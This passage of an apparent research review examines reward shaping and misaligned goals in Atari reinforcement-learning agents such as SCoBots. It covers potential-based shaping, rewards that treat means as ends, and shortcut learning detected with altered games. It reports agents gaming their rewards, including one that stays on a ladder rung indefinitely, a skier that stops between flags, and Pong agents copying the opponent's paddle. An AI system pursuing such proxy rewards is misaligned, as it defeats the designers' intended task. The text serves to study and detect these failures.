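The expert reward in SCoBots, a weighted sum of concepts, does not always have potential form, as the Pong frame from the previous section shows. The paddle is at height 120, the ball is at 90 and rising by two pixels per step, and the weight on the vertical gap is −0.001. Suppose the paddle either moves up four pixels and back down, or down four pixels and back up. It then stays still for a few frames while the ball continues undisturbed. The two sequences take the same time, start from the same state, and reach the same final state.

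With a potential-based reward, the two routes would have the same total reward, because the terms for the states between the first and last cancel. But the gap after the first move is 28 pixels on one route and 36 on the other, so the expert reward differs by 0.008 at that step. It is the same at every other step, so the totals differ. Jenner and colleagues use such comparisons as a general test. A weighted sum of concepts fails it whenever the agent can take two equally long routes between the same states and the sum differs at just one step.

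An expert who wants the guarantee can use the weighted sum as the potential instead of adding it directly to the reward. In this frame, the potential is −0.030. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving towards the ball gives a reward of about 0.0023 and moving away gives about −0.0056. The reward is still dense and favours the correct move.

Rewards for movement can come close to potential form without conversion if they penalize moving back as well as reward moving forward. Suppose the agent earns c for each step forward and loses c for each step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever yields a discounted total of about half of c. If stepping back has no penalty, as in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle task, the total is about 50 times c.

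### The guarantee also protects a bad objective

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, whether or not the designers want them. In a simplified version of the conflict in Kangaroo, again with a discount factor of 0.9, fighting gives a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted return of 10 if it continues forever. A rescue gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode. Fighting forever therefore returns 2 more than an immediate rescue, although the designers want the rescue.

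Suppose an expert gives the agent a potential of 5 while it is fighting and 0 after the rescue. The rescue is then worth 8 − 5 = 3. Each step of fighting earns 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5, for a discounted total of 5 in the long run. Fighting is still worth 2 more than the rescue, and the theorem shows that no potential can change this.

To make the rescue optimal, the expert has to add a reward that is not potential-based. An extra 3 for the rescue would be enough, since the rescue would then be worth 11. Such a reward can correct an ill-defined objective, but it can also spoil a sound one, as the bonus for waiting near the goal did. The two cases are mathematically alike because the added reward changes which policy is best in both. Deciding whether the change is an improvement requires a judgement about the task.

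An expert who trusts the environment reward and only wants faster learning therefore has good reason to use a potential, but one who thinks the reward is wrong has to give up the guarantee. SCoBots lack the guarantee in every game, including those where the score is a good measure of success.

With shortcuts, by contrast, the environment reward is already correct. As long as every CoinRun level had the coin against the right-hand wall, a bonus for approaching the coin would have given the agent the same reward as a bonus for approaching the wall. Neither bonus could have taught it which of the two mattered unless some levels had the coin elsewhere.

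### Means treated as ends

Most relational concepts that an expert might reward are means to an end. Nobody plays Pong in order to keep a paddle level with a ball. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine what happens when a reward function treats such an instrumental goal as if it were worth something in itself. Their example has three states:

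| State | True reward per step | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | The agent stays, or tries to move on and succeeds with a small probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | The agent stays, or moves on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | The agent returns to the common state |

The aim is to maximize the average reward per step, without discounting. The best policy always tries to move on, and the worst stays at the instrumental goal forever, which gives an average reward of −1.

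Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer sets the reward at the instrumental goal to 5, a twentieth of M, instead of −1. Under the designer's reward, an agent that stays there collects 5 per step, while one that keeps going round collects only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues derive an inequality by which any reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal would have been enough to make the agent stay. That is less than 1% of the reward at the terminal goal.

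Their Theorem 1 makes this general for the three-state example. Here V* measures how much more future reward than average the best policy can expect from a state. Apart from a possible change of scale or a constant, the designer's reward is a mixture

(1 − β)r + βV*

where r is the true reward and β is the degree to which the designer has confused reward with value. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, there are values of M large enough and ε small enough that every policy that maximises the mixture earns the worst possible average, −1. The proof uses an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β². For a mixture with 10% confusion, that means an ε below 1/30 and an M above 900.

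These bounds are conservative. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, a β of just over 2% is enough. The instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal, so its value is almost as high. It is about 97 above the common state, compared with 99 for the terminal goal, and a small share of 97 outweighs the true reward of −1.

Klassen also suggests value as the ideal potential. Used as a potential, value rewards the agent for getting into a good position and cannot change which policy is best. If value is instead given as a reward at every step, the agent is rewarded for being in a good position, and the worst policy can look best.

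Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in environments with two properties. Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average. Marklund and colleagues find both properties in 2018 experiments by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained Atari agents on reward functions learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to pass a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward function gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game, so the agent would have received no further reward.

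In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues regard the missed jumps as a separate problem, in which the learned reward function apparently rewarded the agent for almost catching the suspect.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and the paper leaves a version for more complex environments to future work. According to the paper, real reward functions are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, so its definition of confusion is probably too strict outside the example. The paper's games show the same pattern in an intuitive sense, but the theorem does not cover them.

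### Keeping the optimum under any advice

Experts may find it hard to express what they know as a potential. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, looked for a method that would accept any extra reward, preserve the optimal policy and speed up learning if the advice was good. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and others had published a method that learned a potential from the advice while the agent trained. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found a mistake in its proof. The proof corrected for the potential's starting value, which was zero, when it should have corrected for the current value.

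In a test on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal, agents using the 2015 method never settled on the best route. With the corrected method, agents found it, but good advice made them learn more slowly than no advice.

Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the environment reward untouched. The agent learns two sets of action values, Q_env from the environment reward and Q_adv from the advice. When it is not exploring, it chooses the action with the highest

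Q_env(s, a) + ξ · Q_adv(s, a)

The number ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the advice no longer affects the agent's choices. On the small grid, the agent found the best route even with the bad advice. Good advice sped up learning on a grid of 400 squares and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. However, the researchers chose how fast the advice faded based on its quality, which requires knowing how good the advice is beforehand. On the small grid, bad advice faded over 5 episodes and good advice over 50.

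Fading out the extra reward can also fail if the agent still needs it. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for unfamiliar screens, which they reduced to zero over the first half of training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

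They also tested a potential-based method that adds the bonus during the episode and subtracts the full amount at the end. The final deduction has to make up for discounting, so it grows exponentially with episode length. At a discount factor of 0.99, the deduction after 1,000 steps would be about 23,000 times the discounted sum of the bonuses. Agents trained this way never scored a point.

Forbes and colleagues propose an alternative that changes the bonus only when it would reverse a choice. The program estimates future environment reward and future bonus separately. If an action is worse than the current policy on environment reward but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, the program lowers the bonus until the action looks worse again. If an action is at least as good as the current policy on environment reward but the bonus would make it look worse, the program raises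 the bonus.

All three versions of the method, run 20 times each, did better than fading the bonus out. The version that phased the corrections in gradually also did better than the uncorrected bonus. The proof that the method preserves the optimum assumes exact estimates and a training process that never settles on a policy if changing a single action would give a clearly preferable one. The bonus in these tests rewarded novelty, so the results do not show how well the method would work with an expert's weights.

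Both methods keep bad advice from overriding the environment reward. In the fighting example, they would also keep good advice from overriding the score, so the agent would end up fighting.

### Feedback that changes during training

An expert may want to adjust the reward weights while watching an agent train. Bahrpeyma (2026) surveys twelve families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and points out that the classical guarantee covers only fixed potentials. Bahrpeyma finds little theory on how a changing reward interacts with neural networks that learn from their own estimates or from stored experience. It is also an open question how quickly the reward can change without making learning unstable.

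Part of the guarantee does survive. According to Behboudian and colleagues, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential may change from one step to the next if the added reward is

γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t)

The terms still cancel, because each state has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when the agent entered it. If the expert changes the weights after the agent enters a state but before it leaves, that state's old and new potentials no longer cancel. The difference depends on which state the agent is in, so it can influence which policy is best.

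In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set each state's potential to η times the agent's latest estimate of that state's value, so the potential changes throughout training. They proved that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at a discount factor of 0.99. Across 40 Atari games, the best results came with η at about 2, roughly 400 times the upper limit.

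## Experiments on sparse and delayed rewards

The expert rewards in SCoBots have no mathematical guarantee, so only experiments can show whether they help. Delfosse and colleagues tested them against two obstacles to learning. In Pong, an untrained agent rarely wins a point. In Skiing, the agent receives a reward at every step, but the part that depends on passing the gates comes only at the end.

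### The set-up

Delfosse and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on each of nine Atari games: Asterix, Bowling, Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Pong, Seaquest, Skiing and Tennis. Guided SCoBots had pruning, an expert reward or both, while unguided SCoBots had neither. Pixel agents used a standard image-processing network that received the last four frames in black and white, without any concepts.

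Every agent trained with PPO for 20 million frames, or about four million decisions, because the game advanced five frames per action. Each kind of agent had three training runs with different random seeds.

The researchers wrote the feedback in advance as code, without an outside expert, and call it "simulated human-expert feedback". Scripted feedback of this kind is unaffected by fatigue and never contradicts itself, and here it was also based on good knowledge of the games. The tests therefore show what good feedback can achieve, and an ordinary user's feedback may achieve less.

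The program tested each agent every 500,000 frames and kept the version that did best. The published scores are averages over 60 further games, 20 for each training run. They measure an agent's peak performance, but not how quickly it got there or whether it later got worse. SCoBots also started with a learning rate four times that of the pixel agents, so a difference between the two may not be due to the concepts alone. This does not affect the comparison between guided and unguided SCoBots.

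### Pong: finding the first points

The estimate that a beginner wins a point about once in 2,000 steps (the paper prints 2,200) assumes that the ball is equally likely to arrive anywhere in a 156-pixel range. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so a beginner returns roughly one ball in ten, and only six of the 16 pixels give a sharp enough angle to score. Random play actually needed 2,230 steps per point. With the extra reward for keeping the paddle near the ball, a "starting agent" hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, 2.7 times as often as random play.

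At 60 steps per attempt, 820 steps are about 14 attempts, so the chance of winning a point in each attempt is 7%. By the same reasoning, an agent that always reached the ball but met it at a random point on the paddle would hit a sharp shot in 6 of 16 attempts. The opponent misses 78% of these shots, so the agent would win a point in 29% of its attempts. The tested agent had apparently learned to reach the ball only some of the time.

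The figure of 2,230 comes from random play, but the agent behind the figure of 820 must have trained for a while, because an expert reward can affect play only after training has changed the policy. An agent with only the environment reward might also have improved in that time. A fairer comparison would give agents with and without the expert reward the same amount of training.

By the end of training, scores hardly differed. Guided SCoBots scored 17.5, unguided SCoBots 17.2 and pixel agents 16.4, out of a maximum of 21, with standard deviations between 1.5 and 1.9. The guided agents reached their score without any information about the opponent.

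The scores are similar partly because training is long. In four million decisions, even an agent that never improved would win about 1,800 points by luck, and each point is a chance to learn. Finding reward earlier saves time, but rewards in Pong are frequent enough that this doesn't determine whether the agent learns the game.

### Skiing: connecting the gates with the payment

With a discount factor of 0.99, if the skier passes a gate 300 steps before the finish, the end-of-run reward for that gate is discounted to only 5% of its value at the time of passing. The time penalty applies at every step but gives little help with steering, because at 5 points per step its discounted total is about −500 whether the skier is racing or standing still, unless the finish is near.

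The first expert reward, based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags, taught the agent to stop between them. Suppose, for illustration, that the flags stand at x = 60 and x = 92, and the agent loses one point per step for each pixel of distance from either flag. Anywhere between the flags, the two distances add up to 32, so the agent loses 32 points per step. If it skis on at x = 76 and the next flags are at x = 100 and x = 132, the distances become 24 and 56, and the loss rises to 80 until the agent has steered between the new flags. Stopping avoids this extra loss, and the finish is too far away to make up for it.

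The researchers then added a second reward for the skier's speed down the slope. With both rewards, the guided agents did far better than the others. The table also gives human-normalised scores, which the paper calculates as

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

| Player | Score | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference human | −4,336 | 100 |
| Guided SCoBots | −6,530 ± 3,326 | 83 ± 26 |
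| Random play | −17,098 | 0 |
| Unguided SCoBots | −23,004 ± 10,333 | −46 ± 81 |
| Pixel agents | −23,004 ± 10,333 | −46 ± 81 |

According to Delfosse and colleagues, the rewards allow guided SCoBots "to reach human scores". The agents' average of 83 is somewhat below the human score, although the human score is within one standard deviation of that average.

The unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents have exactly the same average and spread. Either one column of the paper's table repeats the other by mistake, or both kinds of agent learned the same few fixed behaviours. Pixel agents on an older version of the game averaged −22,983 with the same spread, which makes the second explanation more likely. Two runs near −30,000 and one near −8,400 would produce roughly these figures, so one unguided run may have done much better than the average.

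The Skiing score combines time and gates, so a faster descent could improve it without the skier passing more gates. The decision path that Delfosse and colleagues print for the game suggests that the agent steers by the flags, but a count of the gates it passed would be better evidence.

### Two versions of the Skiing reward

The paper prints the reward for approaching the flags in two different ways. The appendix uses the distance itself, while the main text uses the change in distance since the previous step. Both formulas appear to have the wrong sign:

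| Version | Printed term | What it rewards if D is the size of the gap | What would fit the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix | D(Player, Flag1).x + D(Player, Flag2).x | Being far from the flags | The same sum with a minus sign |
| Main text | New distance minus old distance, summed over both flags | Moving away from the flags | Old distance minus new distance |

Reading D as a signed distance does not help, because both versions would then reward the skier for going left wherever the flags were. The speed term, V(Player).y, is correct as printed because y increases down the screen.

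*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) rewards an agent in a grid world for approaching an object with 0.5(d_t − d_{t+1}), half the decrease in its distance from the object. The agent also gets 0.5 for standing next to the object, 1 for facing it, and 10 for picking it up. The paper describes this combination as preserving the optimal policy. But if the agent can collect the bonuses at every step, it earns more by standing next to the object and facing it for seven steps than by picking it up, so it has the same reason to stop as the skier.

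The difference between distance and change in distance matters more than the signs, which are probably slips in the notation. The agent loses fewer points at every step it spends between the flags if the penalty is on distance, but earns nothing for standing still if the reward is for the change in distance. With the latter, the agent in the example would lose 48 points when the next gate came up and regain them by steering across. It would have no reason to stay where it was and hardly any reason to leave, so the reward for speed would still be useful.

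The agent that stopped is consistent with the distance version of the formula. The paper does not explain why the main text has a different formula, and it is unclear which of the two produced the score of −6,530. Neither formula includes weights, so it is also impossible to tell how much speed was needed to offset a given distance.

### Reward or pruning?

The guided agents in Skiing differed from the unguided ones in their inputs as well as their reward. Delfosse and colleagues had pruned the guided agents' inputs but kept the midpoint between two objects, which they removed in all the other games. The midpoint is useful for a skier who has to pass between two flags, and the network can find it more easily with fewer other inputs.

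Pruning alone can change scores considerably. The paper describes no expert reward for Seaquest or Boxing, but guided agents scored 2,411 in Seaquest, compared with 1,055 for unguided agents, and 69.0 in Boxing, compared with 97.1. Measuring the effect of the reward in Skiing would have required two more groups of agents, one with only the reward and one with only the pruning.

The failed first attempt is some evidence that the reward mattered. If the pruning stayed the same, adding the speed term was enough to turn an agent that stopped into one that skied down the slope. But it is unclear whether an unpruned agent with the same reward would have done as well.

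How an agent's inputs are represented can also matter a great deal when the reward stays the same. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games with five runs each. They gave one group the positions of objects on the screen and another the positions relative to a chosen object, usually the player. With one type of network, the change raised the average human-normalised score, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, from 54 to 110. Skiing was not among the games. In Skiing, the unguided SCoBots already had relative distances and still did worse than random play, so relational inputs were not sufficient.

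A later study reached good scores in Skiing without any reward for approaching the flags. In *GRAIL* (2026), Shindo, Rößler and colleagues gave the agent logical rules about being to the left or right of a flag. A language model supplied rough initial definitions of these relations, and the agent learned from experience when each one should count as true. The two versions of the system averaged −5,021 and −5,253 over three runs. Agents that kept the rough definitions unchanged scored −5,171 and −5,388, so most of the success seems to come from the rules and not from refining the concepts. These agents trained in a simplified setting, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those of SCoBots. The results still suggest that an expert's knowledge about steering can also enter through the policy, without an extra reward.

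### Harder tasks

Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks, for example in robotics, have sparser rewards than Pong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching one of a few goal states and 0 otherwise.

The first room of Montezuma's Revenge is almost as sparse. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version in which the agent receives 100 points for fetching a key, 300 for opening a door and nothing else. The paper describes the agent's progress by five yes-or-no facts: whether it is at each of four places and whether it has the key. An expert could reward such facts much as they would reward distances, but the facts have to become true in a particular order. For instance, a fixed weight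 on being near the key would still attract the agent to that spot after it had picked up the key.

In *Learning from Less* (Ye, Arenz and Kersting, 2025), agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in grids of 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 squares. A language model drafted rules about the task, such as that a door needs a key of the same colour, and people checked and corrected them. A planning program used these rules to work out a sequence of subgoals. The agent received an extra reward for each subgoal it completed in the right order, and a larger one if it was quick. It could receive each subgoal's reward only once, so it could not gain more by waiting beside the key. Over three runs per setting, agents with this reward learned better than agents without it.

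Ye and colleagues also tried a reward at every step, based on how likely the current plans were to succeed. A positive reward of this kind can discourage an agent from finishing, so they subtracted a constant to keep the reward negative. That may work if the agent can finish soon, but it would not have fixed the problem in Skiing. If the distance reward had the minus sign that its description implies, it was already negative at every step, and the agent still stopped.

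An alternative is to teach the agent useful behaviour before it learns from the environment reward alone. Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, tried this on Donkey Kong, where small early rewards can distract the agent from the longer task. They first trained separate policies for skills such as grabbing a hammer or climbing, and wrote logical rules for choosing between them. They then trained a neural network alongside this system. An ordinary PPO agent scored 4,536, while the pretrained network scored 87,780 without the rules. After further training on the game, the network reached 216,793, with a standard deviation of 125,655.

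In Seaquest, however, the pretrained network scored 1,802, compared with 3,247 for ordinary PPO. The researchers suggest that their rules or skills for that game may have been poor. They prefer pretraining partly because designing rewards by hand takes tedious tuning for each task, but they did not test SCoBots or any other agent with an expert's distance reward. Pretraining also requires a lot of expert work to choose the skills and write the rules.

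Table football comes closer to a test of a distance reward on a hard task. Derstroff and colleagues trained simulated players to control four rods at once, with 150 points for a win and a penalty of 150 for a loss. Their settings also include a reward based on distance to the ball. After about 6.6 billion time steps, agents that received all positions relative to the ball played against agents with the same type of network but ordinary screen-style coordinates. The agents with ordinary coordinates scored 73 of the 50,000 goals. Both groups apparently received the distance reward, so it was not enough to make the agents with ordinary coordinates competitive. The researchers did not report a version without it, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the success of the agents with relative positions.

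## How misaligned goals are found

An expert can correct a misaligned goal only after noticing it, and a high score can make it harder to notice. In Pong, the unguided SCoBots scored 17.2 out of 21 while relying on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues discovered this by reading a path through the agent's decision tree and confirmed it by testing agents on altered versions of the game. Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting neural networks, had not revealed the problem.

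### The discovery in Pong

The first clue came from a single frame, where an unguided agent's decision tree showed that it chose its action by comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. A player might reasonably look at the opponent to aim, but it has to move its own paddle to where the ball will arrive.

Delfosse and colleagues then found that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between the two heights is to a straight line, was 99.6%, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order, was 99.5%.

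If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in its 156-pixel range, a correlation of 99.6% means that the opponent's height typically predicts the ball's height to within about four pixels. A paddle reaches eight pixels above and below its centre, so an agent that copies the opponent will usually hit the ball. The recordings come from random play, so the correlation may be slightly higher or lower in long rallies. In training, following the opponent earns almost the same reward as following the ball, so the agent has little incentive to follow the ball instead.

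Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the ball is also a less reliable cue because it flickers on the screen. This may explain why agents that see pixels prefer the paddle. This explanation is less convincing for SCoBots, which received object positions from the game's memory, where flickering objects do not disappear.

The researchers then tested their agents, without further training, on two altered games. In one, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In the other, a "lazy" opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball, so its height no longer shows where the ball is. With the opponent hidden, the unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents fell to the level of random play. The performance of DQN agents, which learn the values Q(s, a), dropped similarly.

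An agent that used the opponent only for aiming would play less well without seeing it but should still return the ball. The pixel agent failed to return the ball, which suggests that it relied on the shortcut. But hiding an object also creates a picture the agent has never seen, which could disturb it for other reasons. The lazy opponent is a cleaner test because every object stays on the screen and only the link between the opponent and the ball is broken.

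### Why the importance maps misled

An importance map, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others alter a patch of the image and observe the effect. A third kind traces the output backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels.

For the agents in Pong, the maps highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. The maps may have correctly identified the objects that affected the output, but they couldn't show how the agent used them. The opponent's paddle is important both to an agent that aims away from it and to an agent that copies its height. Anyone looking at the maps would have concluded that the agent was following the ball and trying to hit it past the opponent, even if it was copying the height of the opponent's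 paddle.

Saliency maps can be more useful if researchers treat them as measurements. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Akanksha Atrey and others, which found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of the claims they based on these maps. Most of the claims came from looking at a few frames and guessing the agent's strategy.

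Beylier and colleagues instead add up the importance of all the pixels that belong to each object and average the totals over a set of frames. They repeat this on the same frames throughout training. A ball may have a high value simply because it is small and bright, but its appearance in these frames stays the same, so if its total rises, the network must have changed. The researchers also compare agents trained under different conditions and check the results with several kinds of map.

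In a custom version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues found that the choice of reward affected both the agents' attention and their strategies. An expert who adds a reward for staying near the ball could use attention totals to check whether the ball becomes more important during training. But the researchers stress that the totals alone cannot establish whether the policy uses an object, so they also test behaviour, for example by changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout.

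### What a decision path adds

A decision path shows which relation the agent used. "The vertical distance between the paddles" is much more specific than a bright patch over each paddle in a saliency map, and it suggests an experiment. The expert still has to know enough about the game to find that relation suspicious. Delfosse and colleagues could explain why the agent used it only after they had studied how the opponent moves.

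A few sensible paths do not rule out a shortcut elsewhere in the tree. The tree is also only a copy of the trained network, and it may leave out something the network uses. Suppose the network gives equal weight to the ball and the opponent. Since the two are almost always at the same height, a tree that compares only the paddles will make nearly the same choices, and adding the ball would barely improve the match. The path would then correctly show how the tree decides, but not that the network also uses the ball.

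Pixel agents have no such paths because they have no named concepts. But once a SCoBot's path had led the researchers to suspect the shortcut, they could test the pixel agents for it too. An inspectable agent can therefore help researchers find faults in other agents trained on the same game.

### Altering games in memory

The altered games come from HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, which tested 32 of these variations, explains how they work. The original source code is not public, so the developers change a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. For the lazy opponent, they found the value that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever this value shows that the ball is moving towards the player, the program resets the opponent to its previous vertical position,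 so the opponent stands still.

Earlier tests mostly made games harder. An agent that does worse in a harder game may have learned the right goal but lack the skill for the new version. Simplifying the game removes much of this doubt, because a player who understands the task should do at least as well as before. In one simplified version of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In a simplified version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone.

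The study tested six kinds of pixel agent and several kinds of object-based agent, including SCoBots. Each played 30 games of every version. The scores for Pong show that the shortcut is common but not inevitable:

| Player | Original Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN, a variant of DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN, a variant of DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51, a variant of DQN | 5 | −13 |
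| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Human novices | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

The score of IMPALA, a method that trains on experience from many copies of the game at once, fell by only three points, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap. It played the original game worse than most of the others, so a tester who looked only at the original scores would have rejected the more robust agent. The score of the agent with object masks, which saw the objects with the background removed, fell by six points. Both agents trained against an opponent that followed the ball, but neither relied on this nearly as much as the ordinary PPO agent did.

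SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in the study, about 20%. They lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games chosen for a comparison with people, but still did much worse after many changes to how a game works. Some of the changes affect only colours, such as turning the player's boxer red in Boxing. These barely affect agents that work from lists of objects, so part of their advantage comes from good object lists rather than from learning a better goal.

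It is also unclear whether these SCoBots were guided, because the study's appendix states only that the original researchers provided the trained models. This matters in Pong because Delfosse and colleagues had removed the opponent from the guided agent's inputs, and an agent that never sees the opponent cannot be misled by it. The 20% figure is therefore not a measure of how well SCoBots avoid shortcuts without an expert's help.

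### Human players

The researchers recruited people online to check that the altered games were easier. Each person practised one of the 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version for 15 minutes and one altered version for another 15. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions for technical problems or inactivity. The main text gives 128 in one place and 134 in another, without explaining the difference.

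People improved on 13 of the 15 games. In Freeway, their average rose from 18 to 36 when the cars were stopped, while the PPO agent's score fell from 31 to about 8. In Kangaroo, people went from 460 points to 2,431 when the monkeys and coconuts were removed. The six pixel agents scored between about 6,200 and 14,300 in the original game, but none averaged more than 81 in the easier version.

The two exceptions were Bank Heist, where people did slightly worse with extra police cars chasing them, and Ms. Pac-Man, where they did clearly worse in a new maze. The researchers suggest that fatigue or a habit of following one safe route may explain the Ms. Pac-Man result. They count all 15 alterations as simplifications, but the human scores do not support this for these two games, so the agents' failures there are weaker evidence of a shortcut.

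The study compares changes in performance, not skill. It measures every score from the level of random play, so the change is

(altered score above random − original score above random) / original score above random

DQN's score in Pong fell from 19 to −15, a change of −86%. The human score rose from −15.2 to −12.2, a change of +55%, but this is only three points and the uncertainty ranges overlap. With the lazy opponent, people still lost heavily and finished only about three points ahead of DQN. People kept what skill they had, while most of the agents lost nearly all of theirs.

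The comparison favours people in some respects. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' policies stayed fixed. Everyone also played the altered version last, after more practice. The consent form describes the changes as unknown, but a sample instruction page for Freeway states that all the cars have stopped, so some players may have known what to expect. The averages are also rough, because there were as few as eight people per game. None of this explains why an agent that had scored 13,525 in Kangaroo scored nothing once the dangers were removed.

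### Evidence from causal methods

Two other studies from 2025 treated Pong as a problem of cause and effect. The first encountered the same correlation between the heights of the opponent and the ball, while the second examined a different one, between a player's shots and their results. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) introduces COMET, a program that tries to reconstruct a game's rules from the game's memory. It first searches for formulas that link the objects on the screen to values in memory (for example, the ball's height equals one value minus 14), then for formulas that predict how each value changes from step to step. Finally, a language model labels the values with their likely meaning.

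From one game of Pong played by a person, about 8,000 steps long, COMET correctly identified the ball's horizontal and vertical speed. But it also used the ball's vertical speed as the speed of the opponent's paddle. (The paper says "player's speed" here, but its explanation is about the opponent.) The opponent actually moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. COMET's rule is simpler and fits the vast majority of the recorded steps, and the search favours simple formulas.

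COMET thus relied on the same correlation as the agents, but in the other direction, using the ball to predict the opponent. Its short, readable formulas helped the researchers spot the mistake but did not prevent it. The researchers propose letting the program change values itself and observe the results, or asking a language model to choose the more plausible rule. A good experiment would be to place an upward-moving ball well below the opponent. The real rule would move the opponent down, while COMET's rule would move it up. Ordinary play contains few such moments, so more recordings of it might not help.

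Dillies and colleagues did not train an agent on COMET's model, so they have not shown that a correct model of causes would keep an agent from learning the shortcut.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on recordings of a skilled player, which was itself a trained network. They used importance maps to see what the player relied on, and the maps highlighted the opponent and the score display. They then hid both from the learning agents, while the player still saw the whole screen.

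The recordings are misleading for a learner that cannot see the opponent. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and cannot reach it. Shots to the centre therefore nearly always win in the recordings, and the learner overestimates them. The opponent's position is a confounder, a hidden influence on both the action and its result.

The method that Li and colleagues propose, Causal-DQN, is deliberately pessimistic. In each situation, it trusts the recorded results of an action only to the extent that the demonstrator chose that action. For the remaining share of cases, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. Suppose, ignoring later steps, that rewards range from −1 to 1 and that the demonstrator plays to the centre 20% of the time and always wins the point. The recordings suggest a value of 1 for that shot, but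 Causal-DQN gives it

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

If the demonstrator plays to the corner the other 80% of the time, with an average reward of 0.5, the corner shot gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2. The learner now prefers the corner, although the centre looked better in the recordings.

After a million steps, Causal-DQN averaged 21.0 over five runs, the highest possible score in Pong. Three versions of ordinary DQN scored between −20.4 and −20.8, no better than random play. Two of them learned from the same recordings, and the third learned by playing with part of the screen covered. Li and colleagues report that this third version usually starts to improve after about three million steps, so the partly covered game can be learned, but slowly.

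The perfect score is further evidence that an agent can do without the opponent's position, but it does not show that the demonstrator used the opponent to locate the ball. Li and colleagues describe the demonstrator as aiming "kill shots" at places the opponent is unlikely to reach, which is a sensible use of the opponent's position. The highlighted paddle concealed a shortcut in one study but may reflect good play in the other. Testing the demonstrator against a lazy opponent would help to determine whether it relied on the same shortcut.

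### What a lower score proves

A lower score is more informative when the alteration is narrower. The lazy opponent alters one object's movement during one part of each rally, so a drop of more than 30 points is strong evidence that the agent relied on that movement.

It is less clear that such an agent has a different goal. An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun still moves skilfully towards something else. An agent that loses to the lazy opponent may be trying to return the ball but using a bad method to locate it, or it may only be trying to stay level with the other paddle. Both produce the same behaviour in the original game. Recording the distance between the paddles in the altered game would help distinguish the two, because an agent that stayed level with the motionless opponent would be competently pursuing the substitute goal.

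The Freeway result raises a similar doubt. An agent that has learned to wait until a car has passed may wait forever in front of a car that never moves. It would have the right goal, crossing the road, but its rule for reaching that goal would work only in moving traffic.

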